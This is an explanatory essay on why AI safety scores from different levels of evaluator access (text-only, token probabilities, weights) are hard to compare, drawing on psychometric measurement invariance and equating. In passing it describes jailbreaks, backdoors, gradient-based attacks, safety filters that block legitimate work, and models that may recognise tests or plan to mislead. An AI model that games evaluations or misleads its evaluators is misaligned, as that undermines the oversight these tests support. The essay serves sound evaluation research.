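# Comparing AI Safety Scores Obtained Under Different Levels of Access

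## Levels of access and what a safety score records

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves in situations where it could cause harm. Evaluators give the model a set of requests or questions and summarize its responses as a number, such as the share of dangerous requests it answers or the share of ethical questions it answers the way the test's designers consider right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, governments and outside auditors produce their own, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. Readers then compare the scores as if they all measured the same thing on the same scale.

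With some models, evaluators can see the probability of each possible next word, but with others they see only the finished text. The *access level* is what an evaluator may see and do with a model. It is one part of the *protocol*, which is everything evaluators use to produce a score for a model: access, prompts, settings, answer format, number of attempts, and the scorer, who may be a person or another AI model.

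### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model, a neural network with billions of numerical parameters (its weights), computes one raw number for every token in its vocabulary. These raw numbers are the *logits*. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / T)

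Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called the *temperature*. A program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. The *log-probability* of a token is the logarithm of its probability, usually at T = 1, and the log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

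Suppose the prompt is a question about whether it is acceptable to read a friend's diary without permission, and only three tokens have any real chance of starting the reply: "No" with a logit of 3, "Yes" with 2, and "It" (as in "It depends") with 1. The network computes the same logits at every temperature, because temperature affects only how the program draws a token from them. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The probability of "No" rises to 87 per cent at 0.5 and falls to 51 per cent at 2. At 0, by convention, the program always takes the most probable token.

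### What an evaluator may see and do

The usual names for access levels come from security and software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied them to AI and added "outside-the-box" access, a category for documents. The table below follows their scheme, with separate rows for visible reasoning and for model versions without safeguards.

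| Access | What the evaluator can use | What it adds to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Prompts and replies | Question sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks by trial and error |
| Token probabilities (grey-box) | Log-probabilities of some or all next tokens | Scoring without sampling; attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
| Visible reasoning (grey-box) | The working that a model writes before its answer | Signs that the model recognised the test or planned to mislead |
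| A version without safety training or filters | Replies from a model that seldom refuses | An estimate of what the model could do if its safeguards failed |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on data of the evaluator's choice | A search for dormant harmful abilities |
| Weights and activations (white-box) | Every parameter and internal state | Attacks that follow the model's gradients; study of its internal mechanisms |
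| Documents (outside-the-box) | Training data, code, methods, deployment details, internal test results | Checks on how the developer built the model; better-aimed tests |

The rows are not strictly ordered by level of access. Someone who downloads a model's weights can do everything in the rows above if the developer also releases a version without safety training, or if fine-tuning can remove the safety training, but may still know nothing about the training data. A developer can also offer a version without safeguards through a text-only interface. Casper and colleagues place "de facto white-box" access between grey-box and white-box access. It lets an auditor run any process on the model but not copy its parameters.

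They argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, first because evaluators cannot try every possible input and must rely on hunches about which ones matter. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access helps because gradients, which measure how small changes in the input or the weights alter the output, make the search for failures far more efficient. A model that withstands white-box attacks also offers more assurance than one that has withstood only black-box attacks.

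Google took the opposite view in 2021, telling European lawmakers that input/output auditing and similar methods would always beat direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. The more serious objection to deeper access is that an auditor who holds the weights can leak them. In response, Casper and colleagues propose restricted interfaces, secure research sites and legal duties. A year later, Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, adopted the same levels and found that outside assessments were still mostly confined to black-box access. They prefer evaluations on the developer's premises but judge these unfeasible for now. Regulatory proposals have since included formal access tiers.

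The number of problems an audit can find also affects whether its score is comparable with another audit's. If deeper access uncovers more failures, a developer that gives auditors more access may get a worse score than one that gives less. Casper and colleagues draw a related conclusion, that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing the access and methods behind them.

### What providers currently expose

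Anyone with enough hardware can read every logit of an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. The leading closed models run on their developers' servers, and evaluators reach them through a programming interface (API) whose settings the developer controls. If an API returns log-probabilities at all, it typically returns them for only part of the vocabulary. When Google introduced the feature for its Gemini models, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) described log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. One of the two options under test may therefore be missing from the list.

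OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, allows a request to ask for log-probabilities or set the temperature only if it switches off reasoning, the hidden working that many current models produce before they answer. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna permit this, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's separate guide to reasoning lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as rejecting such requests too. An evaluator can therefore read probabilities from some of the family's smaller or older models with reasoning off, but apparently not from the strongest.

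Anthropic supports log-probabilities even less. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers programs written for OpenAI's interface, lists them as "Ignored", meaning that a request for them goes through but returns none. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers must also leave out the temperature setting on Claude Fable 5.2 and cannot turn its reasoning off. The Chinese edition of the compatibility page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, states that from Claude 4.7 onwards, any temperature below 1 produces an error. Testers therefore cannot use a temperature of 0, the standard way of making a test repeatable.

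Google's newer Gemini models give users less access than an earlier one did. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intended, but it gave no reason.

None of the three companies shows the raw reasoning of these models either. Google supplies "thought summaries", and OpenAI supplies summaries on request. Claude 5 and later models also hide the summary unless the developer asks for it. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes this summary, so an evaluator who searches it for signs of deception is testing the summariser along with the model. Evaluators cannot rely on asking the model to set out its reasoning in the reply, because Anthropic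 warns that several of its models may refuse.

The companies give reasons for restricting access to reasoning text. Anthropic cites "preventing misuse". OpenAI discards stored reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation or model family, to guard against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. In 2024, OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took that to mean keeping rivals from training on the reasoning, and objected that developers would be unable to see how the model had handled their prompts. The documentation gives no such explanation for log-probabilities. The companies may well have the same worry about imitation, because a list of probabilities reveals much more about a model than the single token drawn, but this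 is an inference.

### One question, three records

The question about the diary shows how these differences affect a score. Suppose the test counts "No" as the right answer and the temperature is 1, so the probabilities are 67 per cent for "No", 24 for "Yes" and 9 for "It".

An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can use *likelihood scoring*, which takes the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, without the model writing anything. Here "No" is more probable than "Yes", so the item earns full marks. The method ignores "It depends", which was not a listed option. It also ignores the margin, so "No" would earn the same mark at 51 per cent as at 99. The model would score 100 per cent on a hundred questions with these same probabilities.

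An evaluator who can see only text has to sample replies and score their content, which is called *free-text scoring*. The scorer is often a *judge*, an AI model instructed to label another model's answers. Suppose the judge is told to fail any reply that approves of reading the diary, and that each reply continues as its opening words suggest. Over many samples, the judge passes the 67 per cent that open with "No" and the 9 per cent that open with "It depends", so the score is 76 per cent. With a single sample, the item scores either one or zero, depending on chance.

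Human graders could read the same replies and arrive at 67 per cent if their guidelines call for a clear answer and they fail replies that hedge. They might also catch a reply that opens with "No" and then explains where people tend to hide their diaries. Likelihood scoring could never detect this, and a judge might miss it.

The same model therefore scores 100, 76 and 67 per cent on the same question, though nobody has made a mistake. The first score records which of two options the network ranks higher at a single position in the text. The second records how often the model's replies satisfy a particular judge under particular instructions, and the third records how often they satisfy particular people. The first score is more complicated for a reasoning model, because the probability of "No" depends on the preceding working, which changes from one run to the next.

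The diary figures are invented, but a real test has used several of these formats. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) gave models 709 fables and asked them to pick the moral of each from five options. They took the first token of the reply as the answer and set the temperature to 0 where the interface allowed it. For open models they also tried using the probabilities of the option letters, and the results were equivalent. At a temperature of 0 the program writes the most probable token, so if that token is one of the option letters, sampling and likelihood scoring must give the same answer.

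The agreement did not hold when Marcuzzo and colleagues turned each option into a true-or-false statement. Even the best models then contradicted their own earlier choices in roughly 20 per cent of cases. The researchers also had people assess morals that the models had written freely, and found that a moral's similarity to the original only weakly predicted how people assessed it. *MORABLES* tests the understanding of stories, so its figures don't measure how far a safety score would move, but they show that the format of a question can alter a model's answers even when the content stays the same.

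### The model and the system around it

A safety score may also describe the *bare model*, which is the network alone, or the *deployed system* that customers use. The deployed system includes the network, the developer's hidden instructions, filters on requests and replies, and monitoring. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access hides the boundaries between these components, so an evaluator cannot study the filters separately from the rest.

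Safety classifiers can decline requests to Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic lets developers choose to have those requests rerun automatically on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who tests an application with that option may be scoring the replies of two models under one name. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations that have passed its verification programmes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes classifiers for the earlier GPT-5.6 models that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while the model is still writing. These classifiers can pause or block a reply, and they sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

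The level of access can have a large effect on a score. A common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the scorer judges that an attempt to get a harmful answer succeeded. If a bare model gives harmful answers to 30 per cent of these requests and a filter blocks nine in ten of those answers, the system's rate is 3 per cent. A second model that gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of the requests and has no filter would look more than three times as dangerous, even though it is safer than the first model without its filter. The system's rate is the relevant one for assessing the risk from members of the public who use the product, while the bare model's rate is relevant to the risk from thieves who steal the weights.

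### When access follows the developer

These differences would matter less if they fell on models at random. They do not, because each developer decides what its own interface exposes, and the protocol therefore tends to change whenever the model does. Let S(A, P) stand for the score of model A, an open-weight model, under protocol P, which needs log-probabilities. Let S(B, Q) stand for the score of B, a closed model, under the text-only protocol Q. The gap between the two published numbers then splits into two parts:

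S(A, P) − S(B, Q) = [S(A, P) − S(B, P)] + [S(B, P) − S(B, Q)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models under one protocol, which is the comparison readers want. The second is the effect of the protocol on model B. Both contain S(B, P), which no outsider can obtain while B's developer withholds log-probabilities, so readers cannot separate the two effects using the published numbers alone. Whether those numbers share a scale at all is then a question for measurement theory.

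One remedy is to test A under Q as well, so that every model is tested with only the access that the most restrictive developer allows. This removes much of the problem, but the evaluator loses whatever deeper access would have revealed about A. Some differences also remain. An evaluator can run the open model at a temperature of 1 to match Claude Fable 5.2, but cannot switch off the closed model's reasoning or remove its filters to see what the network would have written.

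## Measurement theory: when two scores can share a scale

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. When one group scores higher than another on the same test, the groups may differ in the trait being measured, or the test may work differently for each group. *Measurement invariance* rules out the second explanation. It holds when people with the same amount of the trait have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. The idea also applies to AI if we replace groups with protocols. The trait is then some property of a model, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and invariance holds if two protocols would give equally safe models the same expected score.

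### The definition

The standard account comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, originally a presidential address to the Psychometric Society. Let X be the observed score, W the trait behind it and V the group a person belongs to. The score is invariant if, for all values x, w and v,

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where F is the probability distribution of scores. In words, once we know how much of the trait a person has, the person's group gives no further information about the likely score. The groups themselves may differ in the trait as much as they like. An invariant test of height would still show that adults are taller than children.

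Meredith also cautions that a test may be invariant between men and women but not when researchers divide the sexes further by age. The same caution applies to protocols, since two scoring methods could agree at one temperature or with one judge and disagree at another setting that nobody tried.

Unlike psychologists, AI evaluators can put the same subject through two protocols without the subject remembering the first. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives every language version of one benchmark to the same set of language models and treats the versions as the groups to compare. Its authors knew of no earlier work that systematically applied cross-lingual measurement invariance to such benchmarks. They also note that the classical check for biased questions compares groups of equal ability, but the language of a test affects how well a model performs overall,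 so "equal ability" has no clear meaning.

Protocols raise the same difficulty. If an evaluator switches off a model's reasoning to obtain log-probabilities, the model may behave differently, in which case the change in score reflects a real change in the system. Measurement invariance only makes sense if there is a single trait for both protocols to measure.

### Four levels of invariance

Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, explain the definition with a regression equation:

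score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected score when the trait is at zero. The loading is how many points the score gains per unit of the trait, and the error is the part of the score that the trait does not explain. Each protocol has its own values for these, and researchers distinguish four levels of invariance by how many of the values match across protocols.

| Level | What the two protocols must share | What an evaluator may then compare |
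|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions reflect the same trait | No numbers, only the kind of trait |
| Metric (weak) | The above, and equal loadings | The gap between two models under one protocol with the gap between two others under the other |
| Scalar (strong) | The above, and equal intercepts | Average levels across the two protocols |
| Strict | The above, and equal error variances | Individual models against a common pass mark |

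Wu and colleagues illustrate the middle levels with invented results for American and Japanese students on one mathematics item. If the loading is 1 in both countries but the intercept is 2 in the United States and 4 in Japan, a score of 5 corresponds to a trait level of 3 for an American student and 1 for a Japanese student. If the Japanese loading is also lowered to 0.5, a score of 5 corresponds to 3 in the United States and 2 in Japan, while a score of 6 corresponds to 4 in both countries. The size of the bias then depends on the student's trait level, so no single correction works for every student.

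They then tested real data from the 1999 round of TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools, comparing seven countries in 21 pairs. All 21 pairs passed the configural test and 19 passed the metric one, but only seven reached scalar invariance, the level needed to compare averages. None of the twelve pairs that matched an English-speaking country with an East Asian one reached it. TIMSS is carefully designed, whereas AI safety protocols are usually devised separately by different organisations, so there is less reason to assume that their scores are comparable.

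Researchers often skip checking the intercepts. Wu and colleagues cite a review of applied psychology in which 99 per cent of invariance studies checked the loadings but only 12 per cent checked the intercepts.

Researchers disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. Many regard unequal error variances as only a difference in reliability. Meredith argued that fairness requires equal error variances too, because otherwise equally qualified people have different chances of selection. The same problem applies to AI. If two models have a true safety of 0.65, the pass mark is 0.70 and errors are normally distributed, a model tested under a protocol with an error standard deviation of 0.02 will pass about 0.6 per cent of the time. An equally safe model tested under a protocol with a standard deviation of 0.10 will pass 31 per cent of the time. This gives a developer whose model is just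 below the mark an incentive to choose the noisier test.

Some cross-cultural researchers go further and reject strict requirements as too restrictive for comparing societies. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, lists Welzel as one of them. Welzel created the index of values that the benchmark uses, and another researcher has found that this index is not invariant across countries. The objection is somewhat persuasive when the aim is to describe many societies broadly, but less so when a single score determines whether a particular model passes.

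### How an offset reverses a ranking

Suppose a model's true safety is the share of some population of harmful requests to which it would respond safely, and that this is 0.60 for open model A and 0.50 for closed model B. An evaluator tests A under protocol P, which adds no distortion, and B under protocol Q, which adds 0.20 to every score, perhaps because its judge overlooks harm in indirect answers. The published scores are then 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B, which ranks the less safe model higher.

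Such a reversal, caused by the protocol alone, is called a *ranking flip*. In the regression equation, both protocols have a loading of 1, so metric invariance holds, but their intercepts are 0 and 0.20, so scalar invariance fails.

A larger test would not help, because more data reduces the random error around each published score but does not change the 0.20. With a thousand questions for each model, the gap of 0.10 between the published scores is nearly five standard errors, and B would count as safer by any ordinary significance test.

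### The identification problem

An evaluator who suspects an offset might hope to estimate it from the scores and subtract it. The obstacle becomes clear when we write each score as a sum:

score = model effect + protocol effect + interaction

The model effect is what the evaluator wants to know. The protocol effect is the amount a protocol adds for every model alike, and the interaction is any further amount peculiar to one model under one protocol. Set the interaction and random error aside for now, and take protocol P as the reference, with an effect of zero. The published scores of 0.60 and 0.70 then fit all of these accounts:

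| Safety of A | Safety of B | Effect of protocol Q | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.20 | A |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.10 | Neither |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | B |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.10 | B |

Each row adds up to the same two scores. Statisticians say that the model effect and the protocol effect are *not identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not separate them.

Testing more models in the same way does not solve the problem. Suppose evaluators score twenty open models under P and ten closed models under Q. We can add any constant c to the safety of all ten closed models and subtract c from the effect of Q without changing any of the thirty scores. The scores can still rank models within each group, provided each protocol has the same effect on every model scored under it, but they contain no information about how far apart the two groups are.

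Meredith proved a related result for factor analysis, a statistical method that infers traits from patterns in test scores. Certain forms of bias in a test are "indistinguishable from natural group differences" because both produce the same averages and correlations.

Extra assumptions can determine c, but they need defending. An evaluator could assume that open and closed models are equally safe on average, but that assumes an answer to the question most readers have. Randomly assigning protocols to models would be better, since the two groups would then differ only by chance, but the developer's interface determines which protocol a closed model can take. The remaining option is to test at least one model, called an *anchor model*, under both protocols.

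### Why an interaction resists correction

Model A can serve as the anchor because its developer has published the weights, so an evaluator can run it under either protocol. If Q adds 0.20 to every model's score, A scores 0.80 under Q and 0.60 under P. Subtracting 0.20 from B's published score gives 0.50, which is B's correct score under P.

Now suppose that Q adds 0.20 to B but only 0.02 to A. The judge might mistake B's habit of opening with a polite disclaimer for a refusal, while A has no such habit. A scores 0.62 under Q, so the evaluator subtracts 0.02 from B's 0.70 and reports 0.68. The ranking is still wrong, and it now carries the authority of a correction. Nothing in the three available scores gives the error away. To find it, the evaluator needs all four combinations of model and protocol:

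interaction = [S(B, Q) − S(B, P)] − [S(A, Q) − S(A, P)] = 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18

An evaluator can correct for a constant offset by estimating it from one model and applying it to another, but can estimate an interaction specific to B only from B itself, which again requires S(B, P). Outsiders cannot obtain that score, and an evaluator who had it could compare it directly with S(A, P) and would not need a correction.

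Some interactions do follow a rule. Suppose Q compresses the scale, so that its score is 0.40 plus half the true safety. A model at 0.60 then scores 0.70, and a model at 0.20 scores 0.50. Two anchor models of different safety are enough to recover that line. B's published score would be 0.65, which converts back to 0.50. More anchors would show whether the line fits, but a closed model may not lie on it even if the open models do.

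The choice of scale also matters. A score that is a share of requests cannot exceed 1, so Q cannot add 0.20 to a score of 0.95. Suppose instead that Q multiplies the odds of a safe verdict by 7/3. One model's score then rises from 0.50 to 0.70, another's from 0.60 to 0.78, and a third's from 0.95 to only 0.98. The effect on the odds is the same for all three models, but in percentage points it looks like an interaction. Anyone who corrected the third model's score by subtracting 0.20 would get 0.78, far below its original 0.95.

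### What psychometrics requires for equating

Companies that run school and university entrance tests have to convert scores routinely, because every new edition differs a little in difficulty from the last. *Equating* is the strictest form of conversion. It aims to make scores from two tests interchangeable, so that nobody needs to know which one a person took. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, worked within a set of five requirements that are easy to restate for protocols:

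- **Same construct.** Both tests measure the same trait.
- **Equal reliability.** Both measure it with the same precision. Likelihood scoring of a fixed prompt gives nearly the same result every time, but a score based on one sampled reply per question does not.
- **Symmetry.** Converting a score from P to Q and back again returns the original score.
- **Equity.** At every level of the trait, it makes no difference to test takers which test they sit. Here the test taker's interest belongs to the developer, who should have no reason to prefer one protocol.
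- **Population invariance.** The conversion is the same whichever group supplied the data for it. A formula worked out on open models must also hold for closed ones.

Not everyone accepts the list. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critical comment from the school of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, calls equal reliability "more of a convenience than a requirement". *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a current reference work, sets stricter requirements. It asks for reliability that is high as well as equal, and includes a sixth requirement, equal conditions of measurement, which covers the instructions, layout, timing, scoring procedures and any aids.

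Two protocols at different access levels will usually break that sixth requirement by design. A conversion between a score read from log-probabilities and a score that a judge gave to written answers is therefore not equating, however well the formula fits. Moses describes the requirements as aspirational, and no testing programme is likely to meet them perfectly. The psychometrician Frederic Lord was stricter, arguing in 1980 that equating was unnecessary for strictly parallel tests and impossible for any others. Even so, two editions of a test written to one plan come much closer to meeting the requirements than two safety protocols with little else in common.

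The first requirement can fail even when both protocols name the same trait. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and asked people to rate samples of the models' writing. For guardedness, roughly the tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, the models' self-descriptions correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.2, but even +0.2 is far from agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Direct questions and short scenarios written for the same traits also ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

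Access level made almost no difference in the same study. For the seven models that exposed log-probabilities, Contreras compared the average of 30 sampled answers to each question with the average implied by the probabilities. The two correlated at 0.999. Theory predicts this because both estimate the model's expected answer on a five-point scale. The two methods can agree when the prompt, answer options and calculation are the same. The disagreement in this study came from changes in the models' task.

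When a conversion falls short of equating, two weaker kinds of *linking* remain. *Scale alignment* matches the distributions of two sets of scores, and *prediction* gives the best guess of one score from the other. In their simplest forms, with μ for a mean, σ for a standard deviation and ρ for the correlation between the two tests, they are:

aligned score = μ(Q) + [σ(Q) / σ(P)] × [x − μ(P)]

predicted score = μ(Q) + ρ × [σ(Q) / σ(P)] × [x − μ(P)]

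Suppose that models average 0.60 under P and 0.70 under Q, with a standard deviation of 0.10 under both and a correlation of 0.5. Alignment converts a score of 0.80 under P to 0.90 under Q, and converts 0.90 back to 0.80. Prediction converts the same score under P to 0.80 under Q, which is closer to the average because the correlation is only 0.5. Predicting back gives 0.65 under P, not the original 0.80, so prediction fails the symmetry requirement. Alignment meets the requirement, but it can also produce a table of equivalent scores for two tests that measure different things.

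Interactions are also a problem for both methods. Moses explains that equating adjusts for fixed differences in difficulty between tests but does not reduce errors from interactions between test takers and questions. If two tests cannot be equated, the formula that links them may differ between populations. Dorans and Holland propose measures of this difference, which can detect part of the problem. For AI models, an evaluator could fit the formula separately for several developers' models and see whether the results agree. For closed models, this still requires access to both protocols.

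### Comparable estimands and valid measurement

Psychometrics starts from a trait and a test, whereas AI safety evaluations often start from a collection of attacks and leave the trait vague. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for the attack success rate. It distinguishes the *estimate*, the published number, from the *estimand*, the exact quantity in the world that the number is meant to estimate. Any conclusion about which system is safer concerns the estimands, even though readers may think they are comparing estimates.

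Chouldechova and colleagues define an estimand by specifying a *threat model* with three parts: a criterion for what counts as a harmful response, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. The estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds under this threat model. In a test, a judge stands in for the criterion and a finite list of prompts for the distribution.

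They then give two conditions that are together enough for a meaningful comparison. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which requires that the two estimands be quantities it makes sense to compare. Their analogy is a medical trial that reports survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the old one, a mismatch that no sample size could fix. They found AI studies with the same fault, including one that compared the success of a single response per request with that of the best of 392.

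The second condition is *measurement validity*: each published rate must be a good measurement of its own estimand. A rate can fail this condition because the prompts are bad. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, in which models had complied with between 31 and 52 per cent of them without any attack. Some only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten would have looked dangerous, mostly for answering requests that did not clearly violate the policy. A rate can also fail because the judge's error rates differ between models, which produces the kind of interaction described above.

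A definition can be precise without being sensible. Their example is a criterion that counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply it without error, and the result would still have nothing to do with safety.

Under this framework, access can play two roles. It can be only a means of measurement. An evaluator who reads the probability of "Yes" from a model and one who asks the question a thousand times and counts the "Yes" answers are measuring the same estimand, so the only issue is whether each method is valid. Access can also be part of the threat model. The success rate of an attacker who holds the weights and that of a member of the public with a chat window are different estimands, and both figures may be accurate. Subtracting the second from the first gives the added danger of releasing the weights if both describe the same model, but the difference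 has no clear meaning if they describe two models.

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their formal treatment to attacks through prompts and settings, and say that attacks on the weights or through fine-tuning need a different set-up. Extending their treatment to access levels is therefore an inference, though a small one, because their attack conditions already include the attacker's information. They also exempt testing that only looks for examples of failure. If a model produces even one recipe for a nerve agent, that is worth knowing whatever the estimand.

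These faults are hard to repair afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined the success rate ambiguously and omitted its calculation from the published code. Unless researchers kept very detailed records, nobody can recompute a study's scores for a different estimand.

### Whether a ranking needs less

Giving every model the same protocol removes the protocol offset but does not guarantee invariance. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators cannot assume invariance even between two language models. They mainly criticize the use of human intelligence and personality tests on AI. For the personality questionnaire statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", the trait of open-mindedness explained about 36 per cent of the variation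 in people's answers and about 6 per cent of the variation across 100 runs of GPT-4. They concede that treating repeated runs as a population is disputable.

Larger comparisons support the same conclusion. *GYROval* cites work by Meyer and colleagues on 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Response bias, such as a tendency to agree with any statement, accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people's. An evaluator could change a model's apparent character by rewording such a questionnaire from positive to negative.

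Sühr and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary benchmarks. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions raises its average considerably, though few people would say that this makes the model more intelligent in general. Since developers train on different material, the same score can reflect different things in different models. The same objection applies to safety tests. A model trained against well-known jailbreaks may score well on a test built from them but remain weak against new ones, while another model with the same score may be moderately resistant to both.

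Sühr and colleagues set out, and partly accept, the reply that a benchmark can rank models without measuring anything. They take it from Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who defends benchmarks as a driver of progress. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition, where Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks in 2019. The models' accuracy differed considerably between the old and new sets, but their ranking stayed the same.

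Sühr and colleagues answer that such rankings are stable only when all the models were trained on the same data, and they cite other studies in which results on the original and new data were unrelated or reversed. Competing language models do not share training data, so the image results only weakly support ranking them.

A ranking requires less than a measurement. If one protocol scores every model, it can stretch or compress the scale in any way and still rank the models correctly, as long as safer models always score higher. This does not hold when the scores come from different protocols. With A scored under P and B under Q, a constant offset of 0.20 was enough to reverse the order, even though neither protocol misranked the models it scored.

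Whether a ranking holds across protocols therefore depends on the size of the protocol effect relative to the gap between the scores. B's published lead over A is 0.10, so B is truly safer unless Q favours it by at least that much relative to P. If an evaluator could show that the protocol effect on B, interaction included, is never larger than 0.05, they could defend the order without correcting either score. The same evidence would not be enough if the published lead were 0.02. Evaluators cannot derive a limit on the protocol effect from the two published scores, so they have to calculate how a change of protocol affects a model whose probabilities they know, or run the same models under both protocols.

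## Sampled answers, token probabilities and the number of attempts

Evaluators can calculate part of a protocol's effect before running any tests. The number of answers they sample limits how rare a behaviour they can detect. The number of attempts they allow for each request can determine which of two models looks safer.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully with probability p, and an evaluator draws n independent answers. The chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, since any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful answer more than 95 times in 100:

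(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. A hundred clean samples therefore rule out only rates above about 3 per cent. The table gives exact values.

| Harmless answers in a row | Highest harmful rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Most tests use many different requests and send each request once, so the bound applies to the average failure rate over the population the requests came from. Clean answers to all 300 requests in a test put that average below about 1 per cent, but they reveal very little about individual requests. A model that always fails on one request in 200 would still pass such a test 22 per cent of the time.

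These limits matter because models receive far more queries in deployment than in testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers each harmfully with a probability of one in a million. It produces one harmful answer a day on average. An evaluator would need three million samples with no harmful answers to rule out a rate that low.

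### What token probabilities add

With access to log-probabilities, an evaluator can find the probability of any exact piece of text, however rare, by supplying the text and running the network over it once. If a sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the sentence has a probability of one in ten billion. An evaluator who could only sample would need about 30 billion answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

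However, the interface must return probabilities for text that the evaluator wrote, because a list of the few most likely tokens will often omit the opening of an answer that the model almost always refuses to give.

A harmful behaviour is also much broader than one sentence. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding examples of rare behaviours, defines a behaviour's probability as a sum over every response that shows it:

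p(S) = Σ p(y), over all responses y in S

A model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different wordings, so the probability of any single response is only a lower bound on how often the model gives them. If a million wordings each have a probability of one in a billion, the model gives the instructions once in a thousand answers. Comparing models by the probability of a single response can also be misleading. Suppose one model gives the instructions 1 per cent of the time, always in the same words, and another gives them 2 per cent of the time, spread evenly over a thousand wordings that include the first model's. An evaluator who checks only the first model's wording will find it 500 times more probable in the first model, although the second gives the instructions twice as often.

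*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses three measures of how readily models explain how to make dangerous substances. The first is the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance, which, as the paper points out, misses the same sentence with its parts in a different order. The second is the probability of the sentence's key word, given the words before it. This gives higher figures, but it applies to an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply. The third, the share of sampled answers that contain the key word, comes closest to measuring the behaviour itself, but it requires sampling many answers.

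For a reasoning model, the evaluator also has to average over the reasoning that could come before the answer:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer given that reasoning)

Suppose a model always refuses after 95 per cent of its reasoning samples, and gives a harmful answer with a probability of 0.6 after the other 5 per cent. Its harmful rate is 3 per cent. An evaluator who samples the reasoning once and then reads the probability of a harmful answer will get either 0 or 60 per cent. Averaging over many reasoning samples gives the right figure, but n in the 3/n limit is then the number of reasoning samples. If the dangerous line of reasoning appears once in a thousand runs, the evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing it.

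### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

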